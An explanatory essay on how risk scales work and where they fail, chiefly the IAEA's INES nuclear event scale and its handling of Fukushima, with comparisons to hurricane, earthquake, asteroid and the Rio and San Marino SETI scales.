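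WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November. Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases, but neither had reported a new one since the previous notice of 6 November. The disease had killed almost half of the confirmed patients, but most cases were in one country. On 18 November the Director-General decided that the outbreak was still an international emergency, the same rating it had received when there were ten confirmed cases.

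## INES: rating a nuclear event after it happens

After several accidents in the 1980s drew international media attention, countries wanted a common way to explain how serious a nuclear event was. In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened experts, who drew on scales already used in France and Japan to design one. The result, INES, at first covered only power stations. It now also covers hospitals, industry and transport, but not military activities, deliberate attacks or harm to patients from their own treatment.

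Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Level 0 is for events with no safety significance. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (IAEA, 2009) sets out three criteria, and an event's rating is the highest level it gets on any of them. The table below simplifies these criteria.

| Level | Name | People and environment | Barriers at the facility | Defence in depth |
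|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Release over about 50,000 TBq | | |
| 6 | Serious accident | 5,000 to 50,000 TBq | | |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | 500 to 5,000 TBq, or several deaths from radiation | More than a few per cent of a reactor core melts | |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to 500 TBq, or one death from radiation | More than 0.1% of the core's radioactive content escapes from the fuel | |
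| 3 | Serious incident | Radiation burns, or a worker's dose over ten times the annual limit | Over 1,000 mSv an hour in a working area | One more failure would have meant an accident |
| 2 | Incident | Over 10 mSv to a member of the public, or a worker's dose over the annual limit | Over 50 mSv an hour in a working area | Serious weakening |
| 1 | Anomaly | | | Minor weakening |

A terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion radioactive decays a second. A millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose, and most people receive two or three a year from natural sources.

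### People and the environment

For large accidents, the first criterion depends on how much radioactive material escapes into the air. Some isotopes do far more harm than others, so raters convert each release into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. One terabecquerel of caesium-137 counts as 40 of iodine-131, and one of plutonium-239 counts as 10,000.

One of the manual's worked examples closely resembles the 1957 fire at Windscale in England. A reactor fire released 500 to 700 TBq of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 TBq of caesium-137. The conversion gives:

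- low estimate: 500 + (40 × 20) = 1,300 TBq
- high estimate: 700 + (40 × 40) = 2,300 TBq

Both totals are between 500 and 5,000, so the fire is level 5. The caesium counts for more than the iodine, even though its activity was only about a twentieth as large.

The IAEA chose the size of the release over the dose as a measure because a good evacuation can keep doses low even after a severe accident. In one example, police clear everyone from within 2 km of a damaged reactor, and nobody receives more than 1 mSv. The dose alone would put the event at level 0. The release, equivalent to 42 TBq of iodine, and the damage to the fuel each put it at level 4.

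For smaller events, raters use doses and raise the level when more people are affected. A dose of 20 mSv to one member of the public is level 2, but the same dose to 15 people is level 3.

### Barriers at the facility

The second criterion applies only to large facilities such as power reactors and reprocessing plants. It covers accidents in which the main protection fails but the last barrier holds.

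The manual's example describes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania without naming it. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought there was still enough water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than 10% of the fuel melted. But the containment building stayed intact, and the highest dose anyone outside could have received was 0.8 mSv.

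This accident scores nothing under the first criterion but is level 5 under the second, because more than a few per cent of the core melted. Without the second criterion, it could not have scored above 3, the same as a near miss in which no fuel melted.

### Defence in depth

Most reported events involve a broken component or a skipped procedure and harm nobody. If INES rated only harm, these events would all be level 0. The third criterion therefore rates how close an event came to an accident, based on how many protections were left.

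The IAEA explains the idea with the example of a reactor that has four diesel generators in case it loses power from the grid. An accident requires both the loss of grid power and the failure of all four generators.

- If the grid fails and all the diesels start, the event is level 0.
- If one diesel fails a routine test while the grid and the other diesels are working, the event is also level 0.
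- If staff discover that all four diesels have been out of order for a month, the event is probably level 3, even though the grid never failed and nobody needed them.

In the last case only luck prevented an accident, because grid failures are fairly common.

For a reactor in operation, the rating depends on whether something challenged the safety systems, how often such a challenge is predicted to occur, and how much protection was available. An "expected" challenge occurs more than once in 100 years of operation, and an "unlikely" one occurs less than once in 10,000 years. "Possible" challenges are in between.

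| Protection available | Challenge occurred: expected / possible / unlikely | No challenge occurred: expected / possible / unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 / 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Minimum the operating rules allow | 1–2 / 2–3 / 2–3 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Adequate, but below the rules | 2–3 / 2–3 / 2–3 | 1–2 / 1 / 1 |
| Inadequate | An accident, 3 or higher | 3 / 2 / 1 |

Raters can then add one level for a fault that could disable several systems at once, for bad procedures, or for a poor safety culture. They can't go above 3 on this criterion, because nothing has been released or destroyed.

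A longer example in the manual uses all these steps. During a test, an electrical fault disconnected a reactor from the grid and sent a surge of voltage through the plant. The surge disabled two of the four backup power supplies that the diesels needed to connect. The control room lost many of its readings. The reactor still shut down correctly, and the remaining cooling was more than enough. After about 20 minutes, staff restored power to the affected circuits by hand.

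The challenge was expected, and the operating rules allowed two of the four systems to be unavailable for a limited time, so the table gives a rating of 1 or 2. The raters chose 1 because the cooling systems themselves still worked. They then raised the rating to 2 because investigators found that the same surge could easily have knocked out all four supplies.

The raters also considered what would have happened if the plant had lost all outside power. Staff would have had about 40 minutes to connect a diesel generator by hand, which the raters called "just adequate". Elsewhere in the manual, the IAEA says that just adequate protection against an expected challenge should be level 2, but here the raters chose level 1. The final rating was 2 either way, but because the manual's own example departs from its rule, two careful raters could well disagree by a level.

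This criterion lets INES record near misses, which the Torino scale does not. A month without working diesel generators remains a level 3 event even though no accident followed. When an asteroid misses, its Torino level returns to 0, whether its estimated chance of impact peaked at 3% or 30%.

### Fukushima: 4, 5, then 7

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan off from the grid, and a 14-metre tsunami then flooded the backup diesel generators. The batteries ran out within hours, leaving the reactors without cooling and the staff without instruments to show what was happening inside them.

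A later guide, *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (IAEA, 2014), reconstructs what raters could have known in those first days. The loss of cooling alone made the event level 3 for defence in depth. The state of the fuel was unclear, so the level for barriers could have been anything from 0 to 5. Nobody knew the size of the release, so the level for people and the environment could have been anything from 0 to 7. Given these ranges, the only sound overall rating was "between 3 and 7".

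Japanese authorities gave the Fukushima accident a series of single-number ratings, listed in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield, 2011). On 13 March, the day after an explosion at unit 1, they rated that unit's accident at level 4. The next day, the French nuclear regulator argued for level 5 or 6. On 18 March, Japan rated units 1, 2 and 3 at level 5 each and unit 4 at level 3. On 12 April, it raised the accident's rating to level 7, the same as Chernobyl's.

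Rating the reactors separately had kept the rating down. The criterion for barriers stops at 5, so a core melt alone can't rate higher. Levels 6 and 7 require a large release, and people downwind are exposed to the combined release from all the reactors. Albright and Walrond made this objection in *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* while the rating was still 5. They wrote for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, and thought the accident as a whole was level 6. In April, Japan treated units 1 to 3 as a single event and rated their combined release. The IAEA now recommends this for any site with several reactors, though raters should still assess barriers and defence in depth for each reactor.

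Adding releases together can be enough to raise a rating. Three reactors that each released 20,000 TBq would be three level 6 accidents if rated separately but one level 7 accident if rated together. At Fukushima, though, Japan's switch from rating core damage to rating the release probably mattered more. In April, Japan's nuclear regulator estimated the total release at 370,000 TBq, so at least one of the three reactors must have released more than 120,000 TBq, which is level 7 on its own.

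The upgrade alarmed people. Merrifield, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who by then worked for a company with nuclear business, wrote that it raised questions about whether the accident was getting worse. He thought the rating should have risen a week or two earlier. As with asteroid alerts, the number changed because experts had learned more, but the public took it as a change in the danger itself.

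Merrifield also thought that level 7 might be too high, partly because Japan had evacuated people promptly, although the IAEA wanted to keep evacuation out of the rating.

The ratings kept rising partly because of the manual. When a large release is possible but has not happened, the IAEA expects the provisional level to reflect what has happened so far, so the rating has to rise as the accident worsens. In its 2014 guide, the IAEA instead tells raters to make their best judgement of the final outcome. It adds that level 5 is likely to be more appropriate than level 4 if cooling has failed widely, so Japan could have skipped level 4 by following that advice.

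The guide also suggests calling an event "at least level 3" while the facts are unclear. That rating would have been true at Fukushima, but it covers everything from a near miss to the worst accident on the scale.

### Smythe's charge

David Smythe, a British geophysicist, argued in *Physics Today* in 2011 that INES mixes magnitude with intensity. In earthquake terms, the amount of material released is a magnitude, while doses and deaths are closer to intensities. Smythe proposed a separate scale based only on the amount released.

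The manual's examples support him. The reactor fire, which released 1,300 to 2,300 TBq, and the core melt, which gave nobody outside the plant a dose as high as 1 mSv, are both level 5. A third example resembles the 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, where scrap collectors broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source and four people died. The source held far too little material to reach even level 4 by release, but the deaths make it level 5 too. A reader who knows only the number can't tell whether an accident contaminated the countryside, wrecked a reactor or killed four people.

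Defenders of INES usually say that it was never meant to measure anything. The IAEA calls it "a communication tool" for explaining events promptly to the media and the public, and warns against using it to compare the safety of countries or plants. A scale based only on releases would have put Three Mile Island near the bottom, although a large part of a reactor core had melted. It would also be no use for rating near misses, which make up most of the events that INES is used to rate.

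This is a fair answer to the charge of mixing, but the IAEA weakens it by calling the scale logarithmic, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. That is roughly true of releases. It is not true of deaths, since a level 4 accident can kill one person and a level 5 accident four, and it cannot apply to defence in depth, which has no quantity to multiply. Merrifield repeats the tenfold claim as if it applied to every step, as do Albright and Walrond.

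At Fukushima, INES did worst on promptness, since the final level came 32 days after the earthquake. For a small incident, a delay matters little, and the level gives the public a quick sense of proportion. In a severe accident, the rating depends on the size of the release, which is often the last thing anyone learns. The IAEA accepts that in an emergency the rating matters less than telling local people how to protect themselves. According to the NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, US plant operators don't have to use INES to classify events or notify nearby authorities. Yet Albright and Walrond wanted an accurate rating so that the public would have time to take precautions. If nuclear specialists expect INES to work as a warning, ordinary readers probably do too.

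### The unfinished revision

In April 2018, more than 70 participants from 51 countries and two international organisations met to review a draft of the new INES manual. The IAEA (2018) reported that the draft took account of the Fukushima accident, updated the technical data behind the criteria and added a chapter on public communication because press officers had found the scale hard to use.

The new edition does not seem to have replaced the old one. In NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026), a directive approved on 6 January, the commission still tells its staff to rate events by the 2008 edition. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, an undated page from the Australian regulator ARPANSA, also lists that edition as the one to use. Raters in both countries therefore work from criteria that the IAEA adopted nearly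 three years before Fukushima, and the advice on evolving accidents and sites with several reactors is in a separate guide.

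## What happens at the highest level of a scale

Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 are the only two accidents rated level 7 on INES. Japan's environment ministry lists their releases as the equivalent of 5,200 and 770 petabecquerels of iodine-131. Chernobyl released nearly seven times as much, but both accidents have the same rating. INES is *saturated* at level 7, meaning that very different events all get its highest rating.

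Sometimes a rule caps the number. An INES rating based only on radiation doses can't go above 6, however many people are exposed. The Doomsday Clock can't pass midnight, so each move towards it leaves less room for the next.

More often, the highest level has a lower limit but no upper one. Torino level 10 covers every certain impact above 100,000 megatons, including one like the impact that killed off the dinosaurs, which was perhaps a thousand times that threshold. A top level defined in words can also be open-ended, because a word like "catastrophic" covers anything worse as well. The top tiers of some AI developers' safety policies are open-ended in this way.

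A scale can also saturate because its designers worked from a record that contained no larger events. The CDC based its pandemic chart on influenza, so COVID-19 received the highest transmissibility score, and measles, with an R₀ of 12 or more, would receive the same score.

The designers of INES knew about Chernobyl, yet they set the lower limit of level 7 at only about a hundredth of the Chernobyl release. They evidently didn't want to reserve the highest level for a repeat of the worst accident on record.

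### Chernobyl and Fukushima on a longer scale

Level 7 starts at about 50,000 TBq. If INES continued upwards in tenfold steps, level 8 would start at 500,000 TBq and level 9 at 5 million. For a release of *R* terabecquerels, the position on this longer scale is

7 + log₁₀ (*R* / 50,000)

Chernobyl scores 9.0 and Fukushima 8.2, so they would be at levels 9 and 8. But a 5% lower estimate for Chernobyl would have put the two accidents at the same level again.

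Fukushima's position also depends on which estimate one uses. According to NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased to Level 7*, the official estimate of 370,000 TBq was converted from 130 PBq of iodine-131 and 6.1 PBq of caesium-137. Smythe (2011) lists in *Appendix* three other estimates from the same year.

| Date | Estimate by | Release (TBq) | Position on the longer scale |
|---|---|---|---|
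| April 2011 | Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | 370,000 | 7.9 |
| April 2011 | Nuclear Safety Commission | 630,000 | 8.1 |
| June 2011 | Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | 770,000 | 8.2 |
| October 2011 | Andreas Stohl's research group | 1,592,000 | 8.5 |

Every estimate was far above 50,000 TBq, so all of them gave the same rating, level 7, the highest on the scale. If there had been a level 8, two Japanese bodies would have disagreed about the rating in the same month, and the agency that set it would have had to raise it again in June.

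The ceiling could even have allowed an earlier level 7 rating for the Fukushima accident. In *Fukushima*, a paper for Greenpeace dated 23 March, Hirsch (2011) used a French estimate that works out at about 500,000 TBq and quoted an Austrian one that works out at 3.8 million. He called the accident "obviously" level 7, and either estimate was high enough for that rating. Japan announced level 7 twenty days later.

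Hirsch also calculated that each of the three damaged reactors had released more than 100,000 TBq, so rating them separately would give three level 7 accidents instead of a single combined one.

### Smythe's open-ended scale

Smythe's proposed replacement for INES has no highest level. He converts the material released into the air to iodine-131, as the INES manual does, and calculates a magnitude

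*M* = log₁₀ (20 × *R*)

with *R* again in terabecquerels.

Because of the factor of 20, a release of 500 TBq, the start of INES level 5, has a magnitude of 4.0, and one of 50,000 TBq, the start of level 7, has a magnitude of 6.0. Smythe's formula gives every release in the level 5 range a magnitude between 4 and 5, which is why the Windscale fire, as he remarks, is at level 5 but has a magnitude of only 4.6.

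| Accident | INES level | Release Smythe used (TBq) | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 7 | About 5 million | 8.0 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 5 | 3.7 million | 7.9 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 7 | 770,000 or 1.6 million | 7.2 or 7.5 |
| Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 | 6 | 1 million | 7.3 |
| Windscale, 1957 | 5 | About 2,000 | 4.6 |

Smythe's scale gives Chernobyl and Fukushima different magnitudes, but it rates Three Mile Island almost the same as Chernobyl. For Three Mile Island, Smythe used a release of 100 million curies, ten times the official figure, because he thinks the authorities under-reported the release. The official figure would still give a magnitude of 6.9.

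Both results come from treating the whole release as iodine-131. US investigators concluded that nearly all of it was xenon and krypton, noble gases that count as zero under the INES manual because the body hardly absorbs them. They estimated the iodine at about 15 curies, or 0.6 TBq, which would give a magnitude of about 1. The strange result seems to come from the conversion to iodine, not from the lack of a ceiling.

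Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, defends the high value in two ways. He points out that magnitude need not match harm, since a strong earthquake deep underground may do little damage. This is true, but it doesn't support his case if the magnitude itself is wrong. He also says that US authorities and courts suppressed evidence, and cites studies by the epidemiologist Steve Wing that found more cancer in the years after the accident. Smythe calls such studies controversial.

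Smythe counts four catastrophes in 60 years, including Three Mile Island, and expects another every 12 to 15 years. Without Three Mile Island, his rate falls to one every 20 years, and if only the two level 7 accidents count, it falls to one every 30. The magnitude of Kyshtym is also uncertain. Estimates of its release run from 74 to 1,850 PBq, or magnitude 6.2 to 7.6, so giving magnitudes to a decimal place suggests more precision than the data can support.

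### A level of 10 or 11 by cost

Another way to compare the largest accidents is by cost. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, preferred cost because the same release can contaminate very different amounts of land, depending on local conditions. They counted destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, and added $6 million for each death. They had costs for 174 events, but INES levels for only 72 and Smythe's magnitudes for 33.

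*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* concluded that Fukushima would need a level between 10 and 11 to be consistent with the costs of other events, and the published version puts Chernobyl in the same range. Hakner (2016), in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, gives the costs as $259 billion for Chernobyl, $166 billion for Fukushima and $11 billion for Three Mile Island. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost about five times as much as all the other events combined.

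On the longer scale based on releases, level 10 would require a release of at least 50 million TBq, about 65 times that of Fukushima. One reason for the gap is that the cost-based level depends on how fast cost is assumed to rise from one level to the next. If each level costs ten times as much as the one below, and Three Mile Island is a typical level 5, Fukushima comes out at 6.2 and Chernobyl at 6.4, both below the ceiling. A result of 10 or 11 is possible only if costs usually rise by much less than a factor of ten per level, so such a result is further evidence against the IAEA's claim of tenfold steps.

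Costs also depend on where the radioactive material lands and who lives there. Chernobyl released nearly seven times as much as Fukushima but cost only 1.6 times as much. Most of the Fukushima plume blew out over the Pacific, but the rest fell on a rich country where land, compensation and replacement electricity are expensive.

The third most expensive event on Hakner's list, at $15.5 billion, released no radioactive material. It was a 1995 accident in Tsuruga, Japan, in which the Monju reactor leaked sodium coolant. In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) explain that mismanagement, concealment and tighter regulation can make an event expensive even if it matters little for safety.

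Cost estimates are no more stable than release estimates. In the 2015 version, Fukushima was the most expensive accident, with nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 events. By the following year, the estimate for Chernobyl was well above the one for Fukushima.

### The lower ceiling for near misses

INES also caps near misses at level 3. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues consider a near miss that had a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 accident. If each level is ten times as severe as the one below, the expected severity of that near miss equals a level 6 accident, three levels above the cap.

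A real example is Fukushima Daini, a plant with four reactors about 10 km south of Fukushima Daiichi. The tsunami that struck Daiichi also flooded Daini, but one external power line survived, so the staff had working instruments and could prevent an accident. The highest near-miss rating such an event can receive is the same as for a plant that discovers its diesel generators have been out of order for a month.

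A measure without this ceiling already exists for near misses. Analysts can calculate the chance that the failures that occurred would have led to core damage. According to Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, only the United States has published such results.

### A sixth hurricane category

Meteorologists had a similar debate in 2024. Category 5 on the Saffir-Simpson scale starts at winds of 70 metres a second (252 km/h) and has no upper limit. Wehner and Kossin (2024), in *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale*, described a hypothetical category 6 for winds above 86 metres a second (309 km/h). Wind pressure on a wall grows with the square of wind speed, so it is about 50% higher at that threshold than at the bottom of category 5.

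Of the 197 storms that reached category 5 between 1980 and 2021, five passed the new threshold, all in the last nine years of the record. They were Haiyan (2013), Patricia (2015), Meranti (2016), Goni (2020) and Surigae (2021). None was in the Atlantic. Haiyan and Goni hit heavily populated islands in the Philippines, while Patricia had weakened to category 4 by the time it reached Mexico. Records also show eight storms above the threshold in the western Pacific between 1955 and 1966, but Wehner and Kossin discount them because wind estimates from that period were too high.

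Leaving category 5 open-ended made sense in the early 1970s, when the scale covered storm surge as well as wind and its users assumed that the wind and water of a category 5 hurricane would flatten any building. That reasoning became weaker once the scale covered only wind, because a strong building may withstand winds of 70 metres a second but collapse at 90.

Eos' *We've Already Seen Category 6 Hurricanes* quotes Kossin as saying that "category 5 underestimates actual risk". But he and Wehner did not propose changing the scale, and they wanted research on how the public would react before anyone did. They mainly aimed to draw attention to how global warming affects the strongest storms.

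Most of the specialists who replied saw no need for a new category. Associated Press (2024) reported the objection that category 5 already means "catastrophic damage" from wind. According to the official description, which Contant (2024) summarises, a category 5 hurricane will destroy a high percentage of framed houses and leave most of the area uninhabitable for weeks or months. A description of category 6 seems unlikely to add anything useful for a homeowner.

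Raveen Das, who manages New Zealand's Tropical Cyclone Warning Centre, told ScienceAlert that water causes the most common and widespread damage. Wehner and Kossin acknowledge that a sixth wind category would not address this. Kristen Corbosiero, an atmospheric scientist at the University at Albany, also saw no need for one, but said she might change her mind if a storm in the Gulf of Mexico reached category 6. Wehner and Kossin estimate that the risk of such a storm there would double if the world warmed to 2 °C above pre-industrial levels.

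### Whether a higher level would change the response

The forecasters' objection applies to other scales too. If people would respond the same way to a level 7 and a level 8, the extra level only gives them more to learn. How strong this argument is depends on what the response is.

A top level with no upper limit works well for evacuation. According to the INES manual, sheltering and evacuation are very likely to be necessary at both level 6 and level 7, so even the existing top two levels don't differ on this. Families can't do more than leave, and how far they have to go depends on the wind and on radiation measurements near their homes. The exception is people who can't leave, such as residents of a small island who may need to know whether their shelter will survive a coming storm. To judge that, they need the forecast wind speed and the building's design limit rather than a category.

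For aid, the size of a disaster matters even beyond the threshold for the highest level. A government that must pay for clean-up and compensation needs to know whether the bill will be $11 billion or $259 billion. But an INES level 8 or 9 based on radioactive releases would be a poor guide, because Chernobyl and Fukushima differ far more in the amount released than in cost. Donors would learn more from the number of people who had lost their homes.

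The argument is weakest when people want to learn from past accidents. In the data of Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, costs since 1980 are so uneven that the largest accident can be expected to account for 40% to 50% of the total. A safety analyst who treats all level 7 accidents as equal will miss most of this variation and may spend too little on preventing the worst ones.

Analysts can avoid this mistake without a level 8 by using releases and costs directly. The bigger obstacle is getting the data. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues report that the IAEA has a database of about 4,000 events, but that only regulators and research institutions can access it and only about 400 of the events have an INES rating.

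### Earthquakes and scales without a ceiling

The earthquake magnitude scale has no highest level, although the length of the Earth's faults limits how large an earthquake can be. The strongest earthquake on record, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5, and a stronger one would get a higher number.

Even so, the older magnitude scales did saturate. Charles Richter based his 1935 scale on how far the needle of a particular seismograph moved, and later scales used waves of particular frequencies. In the largest earthquakes a fault can keep slipping for several minutes, which mostly adds slower waves that these methods barely register. By one of the older methods, the Chilean earthquake had a magnitude of only about 8.5.

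In the late 1970s seismologists introduced moment magnitude, which they calculate from the area of the fault that slipped, how far it slipped and the stiffness of the rock. Any extra slip increases the magnitude, so it keeps rising with the size of the earthquake.

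## The Rio and San Marino scales for signals from and to other civilisations

People who work on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, wanted a number to give the press when somebody claims to have found a signal from another civilisation. In October 2000 the astronomers Iván Almár and Jill Tarter presented the Rio scale, which runs from 0 to 10, at a congress in Rio de Janeiro. The SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA) adopted it two years later. No signal has ever turned out to come from another civilisation, so researchers can't check the scale against past cases as seismologists can check a magnitude scale against thousands of earthquakes.

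For the Rio scale, Almár and Tarter borrowed the Torino scale's method of combining the chance of an event with the damage it would do. According to the IAA SETI Permanent Committee's web page *Rio Scale*, announcing the discovery of another civilisation would affect society much as news of an approaching asteroid would.

Orbit analysts can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, but nobody can calculate the chance that a strange radio signal is alien, because nobody knows how common transmitting civilisations are. The signal might also come from a faulty receiver, a human transmitter, an unknown kind of star or a hoaxer. The Rio scale therefore has a separate factor for credibility, which raters have to judge. Peiser had complained that asteroid scales left out a similar factor, the reliability of the data.

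### Consequence times credibility

The Rio value *R* is

*R* = *Q* × δ

Here *Q* stands for the consequences if the claim is true and δ for its credibility, from 0 to 1. In the original version, *Q* is the sum of three scores.

| Score | Type of signal | How it was found | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Message meant for Earth | | |
| 5 | Message sent in all directions | SETI search, steady signal | |
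| 4 | Beacon aimed at Earth | By chance, steady signal | In the Solar System |
| 3 | Beacon sent in all directions | SETI search, passing signal | Within 50 light-years |
| 2 | Leaked radiation | By chance, passing signal | In the Milky Way |
| 1 | Traces of huge engineering works | Old data | Beyond the Milky Way |

The total can reach 15, so Almár adjusted δ in 2001 to keep *R* within 10.

The middle column seems out of place. A message from a nearby star would matter just as much if someone found it in old data, so how it was found affects its credibility more than its consequences.

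### The 2018 revision

In *Rio 2.0* (2018), Forgan, Wright and colleagues, including Almár and Tarter, replaced the Rio scale's scoring. SETI researchers had largely stopped using the scale, and few journalists knew it. It also tended to rate signals higher than most researchers thought they deserved. One likely reason is that the online calculator offered only five values for credibility. The lowest above zero was 0.2, so a claim that nobody could rule out was treated as having a one in five chance of being true.

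In the new version, *Q* depends on three questions:

- *How far away is the source?* From 4 points for the Solar System to 0 for another galaxy or an unknown distance.
- *Could we communicate?* 4 points if a two-way exchange is under way, 3 if we could answer in the same medium within 20 years, 2 if we can understand the signal or study an artefact, and otherwise 0.
- *Do the senders know about us?* 2 points for certainly, 1 for possibly, 0 for almost certainly not, and −1 if they seem to be extinct.

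For credibility, the rater fills in a questionnaire with three parts, each worth up to 10 points. Part *A* asks whether the phenomenon is real and repeatable. Part *B* asks whether the instrument could have produced it, and part *C* whether nature or humans could have. The rest is arithmetic:

*J* = *A* + *B* + *C* − 20

δ = 10^((*J* − 10)/2)

*J* is a logarithmic score for the probability that a signal is alien, and each two-point increase multiplies that probability by ten. A *J* of 10 means certainty, 8 means a 10% chance, and 6 means 1%. The older scale could not express the tiny probabilities that suit nearly every real claim.

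Forgan and colleagues also give reporters advice based on *J*. Below 1, nobody need take an interest. At 5 or 6 the technical press might, at 9 the story deserves significant mainstream coverage, and at 10 it belongs on the front page of every major newspaper. *J* is thus tied to specific actions by specific groups, while the levels of *R* have only labels such as "minor" and "noteworthy".

### Scoring a signal from Proxima Centauri

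On 29 April 2019 the Parkes radio telescope in Australia was observing Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, for stellar flares. Breakthrough Listen, a SETI project, searched the same data and found a narrow radio tone near 982 MHz, which it named blc1. The tone lasted about five hours. It seemed to disappear whenever the telescope turned to other objects, as a signal from the star would, and its frequency drifted as if the transmitter were not on the Earth's surface. No known natural source produces such a narrow tone.

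In *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) traced the signal to human-made interference. Local radio signals had mixed in some electronic device and produced a new tone that happened to come and go in step with the telescope's schedule. The team found dozens of similar tones at related frequencies. Observations in November 2020 and in April and May 2021 found nothing at the original frequency.

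We can score the first report from the questionnaire. Proxima is 4.2 light-years away (3 points), we could answer by radio within 20 years (3), and the senders might know about us (1), so *Q* is 7. The credibility score depends on how generous the rater is. A cautious rater notes that no outside experts have commented yet, while a generous one assumes that outside experts think an instrument fault is unlikely and that only a rare or poorly understood phenomenon could explain the tone. The last column shows the scores from Sheikh and colleagues.

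| | First report, cautious | First report, generous | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, real and repeatable | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| *B*, not the instrument | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| *C*, not natural or human | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| *A* + *B* + *C* − 20 | −5 | 1 | −5 |
| δ, counting negative totals as 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |

*R* rounds to 0 in every column. The cautious total is also the same before and after the follow-up, partly because the questionnaire gives no points for part *C*'s main question whether experts agree on an ordinary explanation or nobody has asked them. A reader who sees the 0 can't tell whether scientists have explained the signal or haven't started investigating it.

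A *J* of 0 would have meant that blc1 warranted no interest. But Sheikh and colleagues thought it deserved a deeper analysis than any earlier event in the project, mainly because the signal was absent when the telescope pointed elsewhere. They were right to look closely, and the rating would have been a poor guide to what to study.

The score on the original scale would have changed. A beacon sent in all directions (3), picked up as a passing signal by a SETI search (3) from within 50 light-years (3), has a *Q* of 9. With a credibility of 0.2, *R* is 1.8, and it falls to 0 once the tone is explained. But the evidence supported a credibility far below 0.2.

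### Whether the product means anything

*Q* is an ordinal score, so its points need not represent equal amounts of consequence, and multiplying it by δ does not give a sound expected value. A discovery scoring 4 or 5 would be scientifically revolutionary without affecting everyday life, while one scoring 10 would change everyday life for ever, but nobody has shown that the second is twice as consequential as the first.

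The product can also hide a genuine discovery. Suppose astronomers proved beyond doubt that an extinct civilisation had existed in another galaxy. The discovery would score 0 for distance, 0 for communication and −1 for extinction. Since *Q* can't go below 0, *R* would be 0, even though *J* would be 10, the front-page level. Cases like this are why Forgan and colleagues advise researchers to publish the components along with *R*.

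In *Deconstructing the Rio Scale*, Traphagan (2019) argued from a social scientist's point of view that nobody should use the revised scale to inform the public. In *Rebuttal to: 'Deconstructing the Rio Scale'*, Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2019) accepted his charge that the interpretations rest entirely on the subjective experience of the scientists who wrote them, but said that reporters who ask why a finding matters want the scientist's own opinion anyway. They also thought 0 might be the most useful value, because it lets scientists quickly label a claim as a hoax or otherwise bogus. Reading 0 that way is reasonable for most claims, but it would be badly wrong for the extinct civilisation.

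Even the questionnaire's creators apply it loosely in their own example. They score fast radio bursts, which are brief and powerful flashes from other galaxies, with a *Q* of 2 and an *A* of 9. By the published questions, *Q* should be 0, because the source is in another galaxy, too far away to know about us, and nobody is communicating with it. *A* should be 10, because the questionnaire names present-day observations of these bursts as an example of full marks for repeatability. The errors don't matter here, since *R* is close to 0 either way.

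Shuch supported the older Rio scale but expected scientists to disagree on ratings. In *Rio Scale*, a 2017 editorial for the SETI League, a membership society he used to run, he joked that two SETI scientists would come up with three different ratings. He trusted only the two ends of the scale and called the rest "tinkering at the margins".

The revision's designers sent it to the IAA for ratification in 2018, according to the University of St Andrews' *How can you tell if that ET story is real?*, but in June 2026 the IAA committee's page still described a version from 2003.

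### Rating messages from Earth

Almár proposed the San Marino scale in March 2005 for signals going the other way. Some researchers think a civilisation that hopes to hear from others ought to announce itself, and others think it suicidal to shout in the jungle. Almár and Shuch (2005), in *The San Marino Scale*, took neither side and wanted to give the debate some numbers. The index is a sum:

San Marino index = *I* + *C*

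*I* is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the signal's intensity to that of the natural background, up to a maximum of 5. A signal 1,000 times as strong as the background therefore has an *I* of 3. At first the background was the Earth's radio noise. Shuch and Almár (2007), in *Shouting in the Jungle*, replaced it with the Sun's radio emission at the same frequency, because distant listeners would probably receive the Earth and the Sun as a single source. At a common SETI wavelength, listeners just over three light-years away would need a dish about 45 km across to separate the two.

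*C* is the character of the transmission.

| *C* | Transmission |
|---|---|
| 5 | Reply to a civilisation that does not yet know about us |
| 4 | Continuous broadband message |
| 3 | Special signal to chosen stars at a chosen time |
| 2 | Sustained message aimed at no particular star |
| 1 | Beacon without a message, such as planetary radar |

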